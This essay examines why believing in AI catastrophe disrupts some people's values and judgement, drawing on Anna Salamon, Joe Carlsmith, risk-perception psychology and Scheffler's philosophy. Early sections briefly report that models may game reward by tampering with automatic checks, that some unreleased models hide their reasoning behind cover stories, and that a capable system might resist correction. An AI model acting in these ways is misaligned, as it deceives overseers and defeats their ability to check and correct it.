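# Feeling the Risk of AI Catastrophe: Why It Disrupts Some People and Whether It Helps Alignment Research

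## What it means to take AI risk seriously, and where the question comes from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some people who come to believe in this risk, and think their own work might change the outcome, become disoriented for a time. Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, described this pattern in a January 2020 essay. She also argued that researchers often do their best work on the problem once it has become vivid to them. If she is right about both, the vividness that helps researchers do good work may also harm them.

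### The risk and the work on it

In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, said that companies are trying to build AI far smarter than all humans, that nobody knows how to do that safely, and that he expects it to go catastrophically wrong with present methods. The reasoning is roughly that a system that plans better than people can reach its goal in ways they don't foresee. If that goal differs from what its makers wanted, preventing them from correcting the system helps it reach the goal. People can switch off a weak system that does this, but they may not be able to switch off one that outmatches them.

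Scher put the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers at about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade in a post reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). These numbers are judgements, unlike the probabilities insurers use, because there is no series of past cases to count. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the takeover story is overblown and worries more about a few firms controlling everyone's information. Other critics suspect AI companies of advertising their own power.

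People who believe the 10% figure will react to it whether or not it is sound, so the psychological question doesn't depend on its accuracy. Accuracy matters more for the question about research, because a very vivid picture of something that could never happen would lead researchers in the wrong direction.

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. The difficulty begins with training. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, a model receives a reward when what it does passes a test, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. Suppose a company rewards a programming model each time its code clears a set of automatic checks. The model can collect the reward by learning to write good code or by learning to tamper with the checks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI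 employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more capable models are better at this sort of gaming. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies.

Models have written out their reasoning step by step, which gave researchers a partial safeguard because a monitor could read it. Mills's sources told her that the strongest unreleased models show less of that reasoning, and that some produce a cover story instead. People can still more or less check these models, but once a system is far more capable than its supervisors, they may be unable to tell a good answer from a merely convincing one. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability in nearly every field.

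Salamon's essay uses an older term, "Singularity scenarios", for futures in which AI surpasses human ability and changes the world radically and fast, for good or ill. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good mentioned what is now called the alignment problem in passing when he called the first such machine the last invention "man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted Good's passage in the essay that circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

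Good thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but he was wrong about the date. His prediction sounds less odd now than it did when Salamon was writing. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

The words "for good or ill" matter because hope unsettles people too. Salamon describes people wondering whether everything humanity has done is about to end, and also whether it might turn into something unimaginably good. Hope can raise the stakes of a wasted afternoon as much as dread can.

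### Salamon, CFAR and the essay of 2020

According to CFAR's staff page, Salamon trained in mathematics, did machine learning research for NASA, and left a graduate programme in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk. In CFAR's year-end post of December 2025, she estimated that the whole field when she started was some twenty people doing perhaps five full-time jobs' worth of work between them.

In 2012 she founded the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. CFAR's *Mission* describes the organisation as a place where people who like thinking about thinking can compare notes on how their minds work. In practice, CFAR has mostly run workshops, which last four and a half days and have about 25 guests and a dozen or so staff and volunteers. Guests take classes on particular techniques and get a lot of time to try them on their own lives. About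 1,900 people have attended a programme of at least that length. CFAR went quiet after 2020 and resumed public work in mid-2025 (CFAR, 2025), with workshops planned for January and September 2026.

One of the classes, called "inner simulator", rests on the idea that a person's real beliefs are what they expect to see happen, whatever they say they believe. Someone may tell a colleague that a project will finish by June, then picture the first week of June and notice that they expect to be apologising for the delay. The class trains people to check these expectations deliberately.

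CFAR did more than teach better habits. When Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,035,000 over two years, it said its main interest was that the workshops connected people with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good (*Center for Applied Rationality general support*). Salamon has since written that most donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors concerned with AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. She was therefore unusually well placed to watch people change their minds about AI, and part of her job was to help them do so. None of this makes her wrong, but the people she watched had mostly chosen to get involved, so they were far from a random sample.

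In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) distinguishes problems that teach a person about the world from problems that teach a person to hide some of it from themselves. A child whittling a stick learns about wood. Salamon, some months into a job as a mathematics tutor, realised that she had been learning how to get her students to act as though they understood her, which kept her from noticing when they didn't. She then applies the distinction to CFAR, whose staff wanted to help people think about AI at all, since most newcomers had only an intuition or two before their attention moved elsewhere. The staff also wanted those people to stay honest, kind and sensible while doing it, which turned out to be harder.

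Most later discussion has been about that harder job. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the essay for a collection of the year's best posts on the forum LessWrong. He praised it but complained that its title described a different, shorter piece. Salamon wrote in the comments that she was not satisfied with the distinction either.

Her evidence comes from conversations over 12 years with what she calls "small hundreds" of people who were somewhere on the way to deciding that they should take Singularity scenarios seriously. Beyond that estimate, she reports no counts. She had no comparison group, and she marks her main conclusion as a guess. She draws three claims from these conversations. The first is that coming to take these scenarios seriously often disrupts a person even more than losing a childhood religion does. The second is that people are sometimes more affected than they think,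 including people who call the whole matter abstract. The third is that visceral engagement with the alignment problem is often helpful for the best scientific research.

She calls the first of these disorientation, in which ordinary values and habits, from resting to telling the truth, stop seeming justified. She offers several causes. A person's reasons for ordinary decency may rest on a picture of the world that has just changed, much as a new atheist may briefly wonder why to get out of bed. The possibility of death, one's own and everyone's, is hard to bear. People may believe that their own choices could noticeably change a very large outcome. They may also lose what she calls the epistemic immune system, the habits, such as distrust of absurd-sounding claims, that protect them from bad ideas and rash acts. She thought CFAR's teaching had sometimes switched these habits off while helping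 people consider a strange idea on its merits. She was fairly optimistic about the remedy. Just talking to someone who had been through it seemed to help, though she knew of at least one person who had judged the topic safe for them and later took that back.

In 2020 a reader could take all this for the private trouble of one small community. Then in September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and colleagues who kept their jobs publicly endorsed it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this public endorsement was new. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke up in the same week. According to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, therapists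 also hear about AI as an existential threat, including from some clients who do not work in technology.

### Two meanings of "visceral"

Salamon's third claim depends on the word "visceral", which she uses in more than one way. Broadly, visceral engagement means taking a possibility in as real. Someone reasoning abstractly instead works with claims, definitions and probabilities without picturing or feeling what they describe. They can correctly multiply a 10% chance of extinction by eight billion lives and carry on with their day unaffected. Salamon grants that this distance is useful to some people but doubts that it is enough.

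But people can move beyond an abstract understanding in two quite different ways, by feeling strong emotion or by forming a vivid model. When she writes that people are more affected than they think, her evidence is that they cry or show some other strong emotion when she asks certain questions. When she writes that visceral engagement helps research, her examples involve no such emotion. She cites mathematicians who want to see why a theorem is true after they have already followed the proof, and the physicist Richard Feynman, who wanted students to connect the phrase "materials with an index of refraction" with something like water. A student who knows the definition but never thinks of water can pass the examination and still be surprised that a stick looks bent in a pond. Feynman wanted students to have a vivid model, a concrete picture of how something works that yields expectations.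 Such a model need not be upsetting. CFAR's inner simulator is a technique for consulting one.

Alarm is the emotional and bodily state of fear or urgency, and a person can feel it without understanding the situation well. Salamon returned to it in 2022 in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, after various people told her they were putting parts of normal life on hold because AI was an emergency. In CFAR's 2025 post, she wrote of the years when she was running the workshops: "I was scared about AI risk, all the time."

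A surgeon whose patient has started to bleed pictures the artery vividly. She knows where it runs, what lies in front of it, and what will happen to the blood pressure over the next minute if the clamp goes on a centimetre too low. Her hands are steady. The patient's brother, in the waiting room, has only gathered from a nurse's face that something is wrong. He is very alarmed but could not say what an artery does. Both have engaged viscerally with the bleeding, she by picturing it vividly and he by feeling alarm, so that description can't be used to decide which of them should operate.

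So the argument from Feynman supports using mental pictures, but it does not by itself show that good researchers ought to be frightened. Salamon does not say that they ought to be, though she doesn't separate pictures from fear very firmly. She says the problem should reach "system 1" (psychologists' term for fast and automatic thinking), which covers gut feelings as well as mental images.

Much of the dispute is about whether a person can picture a danger clearly without being distressed by it. A surgeon can do this with a bleeding artery, but she has had years of training, has seen many arteries, finds out within minutes whether she was right, and is not the one bleeding. A researcher who pictures an AI system slipping out of human control has none of these advantages, and a complete picture would include the researcher's own family. Someone might reasonably hold that a calm person hasn't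 pictured the whole outcome. Someone else might answer that alignment researchers mostly need to picture how a training process rewards the wrong thing, which is no more frightening than a leaking pipe.

If the second person is right, the disruption Salamon described is mostly avoidable, and people could get the benefit to research without it. If the first is right, the disruption is closer to a necessary part of getting that benefit. The answer may also differ from person to person, or change with practice, so that the fear comes early and fades while the picture stays.

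## How an abstract belief becomes a felt one

Many people who accept the argument for AI risk at first neither picture the catastrophe nor fear it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith first heard about the risk at a picnic in 2013, from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He then read the arguments and thought them strong enough to take seriously. By 2017 he was working at the institute, but the risk still did not feel real to him. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls looking at farmland from a bus window and wondering whether he ought to imagine it covered in computers. He could picture charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, and body bags when he thought about engineered diseases. Late one night he asked a man passing through the office kitchen how to picture AI killing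 everyone, and the man said "whirling knives."

Some of the people Carlsmith met in the field were frightened or depressed. Many others agreed with the argument but still expected to live ordinary lives, and he doubts that most of them were deliberately protecting themselves.

### Why a probability stirs so little feeling

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed evidence from several parts of psychology and proposed that feelings about risk have causes of their own. Researchers had long assumed that people make risky choices by combining how bad each outcome would be with how likely it is, and had treated feelings as a by-product. A person's considered judgement of a risk depends mostly on its probability and severity, while the dread they feel depends more on how vividly they can imagine the outcome, whether they have lived through anything like it, and how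 soon it might happen. Dread hardly changes when the probability does. Many people are afraid of flying but drive without worry, even though they know a car crash is more likely. When judgement and feeling conflict, people often act on the feeling.

On this account, people feel little about a 10% chance of extinction because it gives them almost nothing concrete to react to. Nobody has lived through an extinction, few can imagine AI causing one, and the date is vague. Raising the figure to 20% wouldn't make people feel much more.

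An experiment with a card game gives an extreme case of knowing a risk without feeling it. Players drew cards from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who stuck with them lost money overall. The other two paid $50 and were safer. Healthy players developed a small stress response in the skin just before they drew from a dangerous deck, but patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not. These patients understood the game and wanted to win, yet they returned to the dangerous decks a few turns after each big loss and often went bankrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the injury may have caused the lack of fear and the bad choices separately.

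Feelings also respond weakly to size. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed shoppers in two malls about migratory birds that die in ponds of waste oil. Three groups of about 285 people read that about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died this way every year and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. Each person then gave the most their household would agree to pay for the nets each year through higher prices. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. A hundred times as many birds raised the average by about a tenth, and even that difference was not statistically significant in most tests. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity.

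Retellings of the bird study usually leave out its weaknesses. Exxon paid for it after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when the company expected damage claims based on similar surveys. One of the researchers, Kevin Boyle, has written that Exxon put no pressure on the team. The team discarded 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or objected to the question. Respondents also read that the dying birds made up "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the region's 8.5 million birds, and they could reasonably have considered any of these losses small.

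In a 2010 foreword, Boyle wrote that researchers still find it hard to detect sensitivity to scale when each person sees only one quantity. They find more of it when people can compare several quantities. This matters for extinction because someone who hears that eight billion people might die has no other number to compare it with, much like the shoppers.

The psychologist Paul Slovic has applied the same point to human lives. In his account, the first death moves people a great deal and each further death adds less, until many victims may move them less than a single identifiable person would. He calls this psychic numbing. The bird survey is consistent with concern leveling off as numbers grow, but it doesn't show concern falling. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, suggests that people unmoved by the number of deaths think of their friends and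 family.

Later tests of this research have had mixed results. Slovic and Ellen Peters, in *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006), use the term "affect heuristic" for judging a risk by how one feels about it. One sign of it is that people who learn that a technology is riskier also tend to judge it less useful, even without new information about its uses. Efendic repeated the experiment behind that claim in *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) and got largely the same result.

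A well-known experiment on probability fared worse. Its designers, who included one of Loewenstein's co-authors, asked people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. They reported that the kiss became relatively more attractive when people had only a 1% chance of getting whichever prize they chose, as if an exciting prize made them care less about the odds. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment for *Many Labs 2*, which tested 28 psychology findings with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the findings held up, but the kiss result didn't, and the new data showed a very small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* page lists no other replication. This result weakens the broad claim that strong feelings of any sort make people ignore the odds. It bears less directly on dread,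 since the experiment involved nothing frightening.

### What turns the belief into a feeling

If feelings depend on mental images, closeness and experience, a person may start to feel a risk even when their estimate of it has hardly changed. This often begins with a concrete image. Carlsmith lacked one, partly because any detailed image of a future disaster is probably wrong, and he had grown so wary of science fiction that he imagined nothing at all. He had talked to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but it had not occurred to him to imagine a smarter version of it.

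Nearness in time can also make an abstract belief a felt one. When a doctor tells a patient they have months to live, the estimate is new, but the patient already knew most of what overwhelms them (that they will die, that life is short, that they love certain people). Likewise, someone who has always put the risk from AI at 10% may feel very little while they expect dangerous systems in forty years, and a great deal once they expect them in three.

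Encountering a capability first-hand can have an even stronger effect. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones. In April 2023 he opened a paper about 25 artificial characters who lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He became more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation too, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he had not doubted it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, presumably had as much warning as anyone about his company's products, yet Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he felt sad while using AI tools, including his own company's. He was sad about becoming obsolete and did not mention extinction, but his feeling also came from using the technology himself.

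Other people's reactions also matter. PauseAI points out that people take their sense of what is normal from those around them, so a person may read something alarming about extinction, go to lunch with colleagues who are talking about holidays, and gradually stop thinking about it. Colleagues who become alarmed can have the opposite effect.

In February 2026 the OpenAI engineer Hieu Pham posted on X: "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "finally" suggests he had known the argument for some time. According to The New Indian Express, he went on to ask what would be left for humans to do once AI became "overly good", and wrote that this was a matter of when, not if. So at least part of the threat he felt was to people's purpose, which is a very different concern from everyone dying. One user replied that people had felt the same way about the printing press and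 the internet, and had adapted.

Pham didn't explain in his post what changed his mind, and several likely causes were present at once. Axios reported it alongside the departures that week of an Anthropic researcher and an OpenAI researcher, and a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer that drew 56 million views in 36 hours. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when only a few people were warning about the coming pandemic. SFist (2026) reports that he based his alarm on two models OpenAI and Anthropic released on 5 February.

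Anyone who became worried that week because so many others were worried should have asked how many of them were reacting to the same two models. Ten engineers who have each seen something different provide more evidence than ten who have all used the same new product, but a reader scrolling through their posts may find both groups equally alarming.

### Why a lagging gut leads to errors

Carlsmith used to treat his lack of fear as a warning that the argument might be wrong. He still thinks a calm gut can be informative, but he now trusts it less on this subject, because gut feelings are a poor guide to things that have not happened yet. Young men setting off for war may agree that the trenches will be horrible and that friends will die, yet still be shocked when they get there, so their earlier calm was no evidence about what the trenches would be like.

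His main argument is about probabilities. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems in a few years' time will be impressive enough to move their estimate of catastrophe to 30%. Otherwise, they expect to end up at 5%. Their estimate today should be the average of those two, weighted by how likely each is:

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 24% + 1% = 25%

Suppose someone thinks impressive AI systems have an 80% chance of arriving, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if they arrive and 5% if they don't. Their estimate today should be 25%. They will probably become more worried, and there is nothing wrong with that, because an 80% chance of going up by 5 points and a 20% chance of going down by 20 points give an expected change of zero. Their estimate would be inconsistent if they said 10% today because the future systems feel remote. That would make sense only if they thought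 the systems had a 20% chance of arriving.

Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which did not exist when he was writing. He imagines someone who is 80% confident that it will be "scary smart" and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. That person should already put the chance at 42%. Before GPT-6 arrives, though, they might guess that even a scary version would only bring them to 20%. They would then agree that, if it turns out to be scary, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, because they expect to think the ticket is worth $20. When the model arrives and frightens them, they think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30. Nobody could collect on such a ticket, but people can make the same mistake in decisions that matter more, such as how many years to spend on alignment research.

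The same reasoning limits how much anyone can expect their worry to grow. Someone who puts the risk at 1% cannot also think it 60% likely that they will one day put it at 2%, because their expected future estimate would then be at least 1.2%. In general, nobody should think their estimate has more than a 50% chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think their estimate has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

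Carlsmith found the error in his own work. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. So he was predicting that if he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

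### Whether the later feeling is the better guide

The arithmetic shows that the person who says 10% now and 30% later has made a mistake, but not which estimate is wrong. Carlsmith advises raising the 10%, but the 30% could be the mistake, because a vivid demonstration is frightening whether or not it reveals anything new about the danger. He gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They should not raise their estimate in advance to match.

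The psychology gives this objection a good deal of support. If dread barely registers the difference between 1% and 10%, then a person with a clear picture of disaster may be as frightened by a remote risk as by a serious one. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had read sad newspaper stories gave higher estimates of the risk of death from floods and disease. They also note that someone could easily redesign the card game so that the risky decks paid best, in which case the patients who felt no fear would come out ahead. They suspect that something like this happens with pensions, where frightened savers have put their money in bonds and missed the much larger long-run returns on shares. (Fear also changes what people attend to and remember, which makes it harder to check one's own estimate while afraid.)

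Carlsmith considers it a judgement call. He tends to trust his future self because that person will have seen more, particularly about things that are hard to grasp from a distance. He writes that a journalist may have the right casualty count, but that he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. This example supports less than he needs, because the soldier knows better than the journalist how bad a death is, but the journalist may still be the better source on how many people will die next month. First-hand experience of an AI system can teach someone how much a catastrophe would matter, or what losing control of a machine might be like, without telling them how likely it is. It should change their estimate of the probability only when the system does something they had not expected, or when they learn something about how it works.

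Carlsmith accepts that feelings up close can also be too weak. People get used to things quickly, and a machine that passes a programming interview may seem harmless to someone sitting in their usual flat with their usual back pain. If his future self looks at a very advanced system and feels calm, he thinks that should count too. He also reports that his own worry goes up and down. On some days he cannot see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument sounds oddly specific. One reader calculated that someone following the rules of probability should have less than a half a percent chance of moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times. When someone's estimate does swing this much, the cause is probably their mood or, as Katja Grace, a researcher who helped with the essay, suggested, whichever argument they happen to remember that day.

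A steady rise in worry can be reasonable. In Grace's example, a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. They could have predicted this rise, but it is only two points. Passengers who jump to 50% when they see no sign have either learned something else about the river or never taken in what they said they believed.

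Carlsmith thinks someone who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right should say "oops" and change their estimate, rather than keep the old one for consistency. But he doesn't recommend that everyone try to feel the danger more strongly. He writes that making doom vivid isn't always productive, and that staying motivated and avoiding depression is a separate skill. He specifically warns anyone tempted to go into "emergency" mode and start burning through their resources.

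## How the belief unsettles ordinary values and judgement

Once the danger from AI feels real, people can struggle with decisions that have nothing to do with AI. Salamon imagines someone who used to buy an occasional hot cocoa and thought this was fine because they had nothing important to do with the money. Now they wonder whether to give up cocoa for good or agonise over it each time, and whether buying one would mean they don't care. She saw people become just as unsure about free time and a full night's sleep.

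Another of her characters is at the beach because it was on a to-do list, since someone who wants to do good must not burn out. The character has brought friends, beer and a guitar, but can no longer just hang out. To this character, the friends seem to be making "meaningless mouth-noises" that have no bearing on what will eventually happen to everyone.

Hobbies lose their appeal in much the same way. A person who learned mathematics for its own sake and read history for fun decides that studying decision theory, or whatever else people have labelled relevant to AI risk, would be vastly more valuable. At work, someone who used to learn skills and find meaning in a job comes to think they are helping no one. Salamon also mentions people losing interest in a PhD programme, a dance club or a partner's work.

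People can also lose their moral judgement. Some conclude that expedience matters more than honesty when the stakes are cosmic, and they become unsure whether others working on the problem still believe in ordinary morality. One of her characters reasons that happiness is valuable, so they ought to hope for an AI that fills the universe with copies of a mouse having the same orgasm over and over. They then wonder why a "valuable" future doesn't feel more motivating. Another decides that AI risk is so important that they should pick a random person at MIRI or at CEA, an effective altruism organisation, and assume that person knows more about their career than they do.

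The person with the mice and the person with the career have made related mistakes. One feels that a future sounds awful and the other that a job sounds wrong for them, but both have stopped counting their reactions as evidence, though the reactions might be informative.

### When a value loses its reason

Salamon explains much of this by comparing it to losing a childhood religion. Suppose a woman gets out of bed each morning because God has a purpose for her day, and cares about her friends because God wants her to. Then she stops believing in God. Getting up and caring about friends are still good ideas, as nearly all atheists would agree, but for a while she isn't sure of either.

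She held a value for one reason, which she no longer accepts. Other reasons supported the value all along, but she had never needed them and perhaps never noticed them, so she is unsure of the value until she finds them. She can't keep everything as it was, because some things do change when she stops believing in God. For instance, she no longer has a reason to pray. She has to work out which of her habits still make sense, and in the meantime she may doubt all of them.

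The person with the cocoa is in a similar position. They thought a small treat was fine because their money couldn't do anything important, and now they think it could. The treat may still be fine for other reasons, but they have to work out what those are.

Honesty is a harder case. Salamon says that the justification many people grew up with no longer holds when their surroundings change, but that honesty is also valuable for other reasons, many of which apply even more strongly when the stakes are high. She doesn't list those reasons.

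A researcher might have learned as a child that lying hurts people's feelings and spoils friendships. She now believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction, and she is raising money for a research group. A donor asks whether the group's method will work. She thinks it has a 5% chance, but she could say it looks very promising. Judged by what she learned as a child, the lie would be a small wrong to one donor. But she is weighing that wrong against eight billion lives, so she starts to feel that she has a duty to lie.

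She is wrong to scale up the benefit of the lie while still counting its harm as one spoiled friendship, because the harm grows with the stakes too. If the donor funds a method that probably won't work, a better one may go without money. Other researchers may hear that the method is promising and build on it. Few outsiders can check claims about alignment, so the field relies on people admitting when their ideas are weak. And once people learn that she distorts the truth when the stakes are high, they have no reason to believe what she tells them about extinction.

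This argument doesn't rule out every lie. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter can invent a case in which nobody finds out and nothing goes wrong. Higher stakes shouldn't sway people who think lying is wrong whatever the consequences, so one would expect the disruption to be worst among people who justify their values by outcomes. Kaj Sotala, who commented on Salamon's essay that most of the disruptions had happened to him, says that part of his recovery was explicitly rejecting excessive versions of that outlook.

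### Losing a faith or gaining one

Zvi Mowshowitz liked Salamon's religious comparison but thought she had it backwards, replying that taking the Singularity seriously is more like finding God than losing him. Losing faith would be an odd reason to worry about buying hot cocoa, but a new believer might feel that cocoa was forbidden. New believers also don't usually wonder why they should get up in the morning, because religions tend to have good answers to that. In his view, the old reasons for enjoying cocoa still hold, but the person has found something enormously important that they might be able to influence, and everything else now looks worth sacrificing to it. He meant that a new and overriding cause affects a person in much the same way whether it is true or false, not that the Singularity is a religion.

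Ben Pace, who later worked on LessWrong, answered that losing faith in civilisation's ability to cope does feel like losing a religion. A person may have always assumed that competent adults somewhere will deal with a threat this large. When they stop believing it, "the power that 'made things okay' is gone from the world."

If the belief unsettles people the way losing a faith does, they would feel they had lost the reasons for their values. They would doubt whether anything is worth caring about, even things that take no time or money, and they would recover by finding new reasons for their old values. If it is like gaining a faith, they would have plenty of purpose but feel troubled about whatever competes with the cause for time, money or attention. They would recover by limiting how much they give to the cause.

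Most of Salamon's list fits Mowshowitz's version better, because cocoa, afternoons at the beach, history books and day jobs all compete with the cause. She mentions trouble getting out of bed when describing new atheists, but doesn't list it for people who take AI seriously. The person puzzling over the mice fits her version better, because they have lost track of what a good future would be and nothing is competing with the cause. Asking a stranger at MIRI to choose one's career could fit either version. A convert might ask because they want a priest, and someone who has lost a faith might ask because they no longer trust their own judgement.

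The two versions have different implications for someone who expects a catastrophe and is sure they can't do anything about it. On Mowshowitz's view, this person can enjoy their cocoa because they have no mission to spend the money on. On Pace's view, they have still lost their safety net, and may be worse off for having nothing to do about it. The OpenAI engineer Hieu Pham, who asked in February what would be left for humans to do, sounds more like someone who has lost something than someone with a new calling. But one post is weak evidence, and Salamon mostly talked with people who were drawn to the problem, so her conversations can't show which view is right. Many people probably lose the safety net and find the cause at about the same time.

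Pace also described how, at university, he would only spend time with people who cared about existential risk, even when he didn't connect with them, because everyone else seemed dull and unimportant. For about six months, whenever he met someone, he began by listing ten to fifteen topics they could discuss and working out which were most useful and what order to take them in. Many people found this so taxing that they stopped wanting to see him. He was confused, and thought he must not be providing them with enough value. He couldn't talk to his mother about politics, because she didn't reason from first principles. When he told his family that the world might end and he should do something about it, they thought it sounded mad and ignored it.

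On his twentieth birthday he invited ten friends round and gave them a half-hour slide presentation on his life plan. About a week later he realised that the talk had covered how to judge a plan but not how to come up with one. He had taken the one option people talked about that passed his test, publishing machine learning papers, and it was a terrible choice for him. He still remembers the party fondly. After the talk they ate cake and read dialogues aloud in funny voices.

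Pace calls these difficulties "transitional problems, not the main effects." He says that engaging with CFAR's ideas and with important goals for humanity made him more competent and more honest and led to his strongest friendships. When Salamon asked why he called the problems transitional and what had caused them, he wasn't sure, but he thought his own view of the world had been too shaky to take in anyone else's without feeling lost. As he wrote more and found that his ideas held up, he could listen to people again. He had also believed that his career depended on good grades, which he was bad at getting, and he was constantly afraid. He relaxed when he found he could get work through people who already trusted him.

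That last cause has little to do with AI. Many students fear for their careers and become hard to be around, and most of them grow out of it. Pace also got a job he wanted in the community whose ideas had disrupted him, so one would expect him to remember the period fondly. Someone who went through the same six months but found no job or friends might not describe it as a transition.

Rose Hadshar's partner discovered effective altruism and argued with her until it seemed she must either say she didn't care that more children would die of malaria or admit defeat. She admitted defeat, took a job she really didn't like and did it out of duty. D. H. Lawrence's novel *Women in Love* got her out of this by leaving her feeling that life was too short to be miserable. Later she deliberately tried to take her work more seriously. She knew this was risky and assumed that knowing it would protect her,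 but she again became unhappy, stressed and exhausted, and for a while went back to working nine to five. Her first episode was about malaria, which suggests that any sufficiently demanding cause can have some of the effects Salamon describes.

### How much depends on humanity carrying on

Salamon assumes that people still have other reasons to value honesty, friendship and hobbies when the old reason no longer holds. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which became the core of his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, give grounds for thinking that the lost reason is a very important one for many of the things people value. By "afterlife" he means that other people will go on living after we die, which nearly everyone takes for granted.

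Samuel Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. Most people would be horrified, even though they would already be dead, partly because everyone they love who is still alive would die. He then asks what they would do with their remaining years. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer might well lose heart, because the cure may be decades away and even an immediate one would help people for only a short time. People might well lose heart in much political activism, putting up new buildings and protecting the environment for the same reasons. They would probably be less keen to have children. Scheffler expects them to see weaker reasons for such projects, to feel less when the projects go well or badly, and to doubt that the projects were worthwhile at all.

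To separate this from grief for particular people, Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, and the last generation grows old. People sink into apathy, and even sex loses so much of its appeal that the government opens pornography shops to revive it. Scheffler thinks something like this is plausible, though he admits he is speculating and doesn't insist on the details. He is surprised that people take ordinary death so much more calmly. Everyone now alive will die, yet world leaders don't hold crisis meetings about it, and scientists cheerfully work on cures they don't expect to live to see. He concludes that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

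Scheffler accepts that people would give up on goals they can't reach, and an obvious objection is that this needs no philosophy to explain. But he is struck by how many of the goals people happily pursue now will succeed only after they are dead, which shows how much they count on others still being around.

If he is right, some of the disorientation Salamon saw was not a mistake. In *Thought experiment 13*, Edmonds (2025) describes a historian writing about the French Revolution, whose work seems worth doing only as part of an ongoing human enterprise. A person who can no longer enjoy reading history may have noticed that its value to them depends on the same thing.

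But Scheffler's asteroid is certain to hit, and most people who worry about AI are not certain of extinction. For a project that is worth something only if humanity survives, a 10% chance of extinction removes a tenth of the expected value, which is hardly a reason to drop it. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely is much closer to the position Scheffler describes. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and loses all interest in history is reacting to something else, perhaps a vivid picture of the bad outcome or the thought that they ought to be doing something different.

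The philosopher Susan Wolf replied to Scheffler in the 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she agrees that news of humanity's end would be unsettling at first, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't in due course "snap out of it". Both philosophers discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because the end is billions of years away, but Scheffler's view implies that the boy would have a point if it were eighty years away. Wolf thinks he should do his homework either way, since people would still have time to make beautiful things, gain wisdom and help each other.

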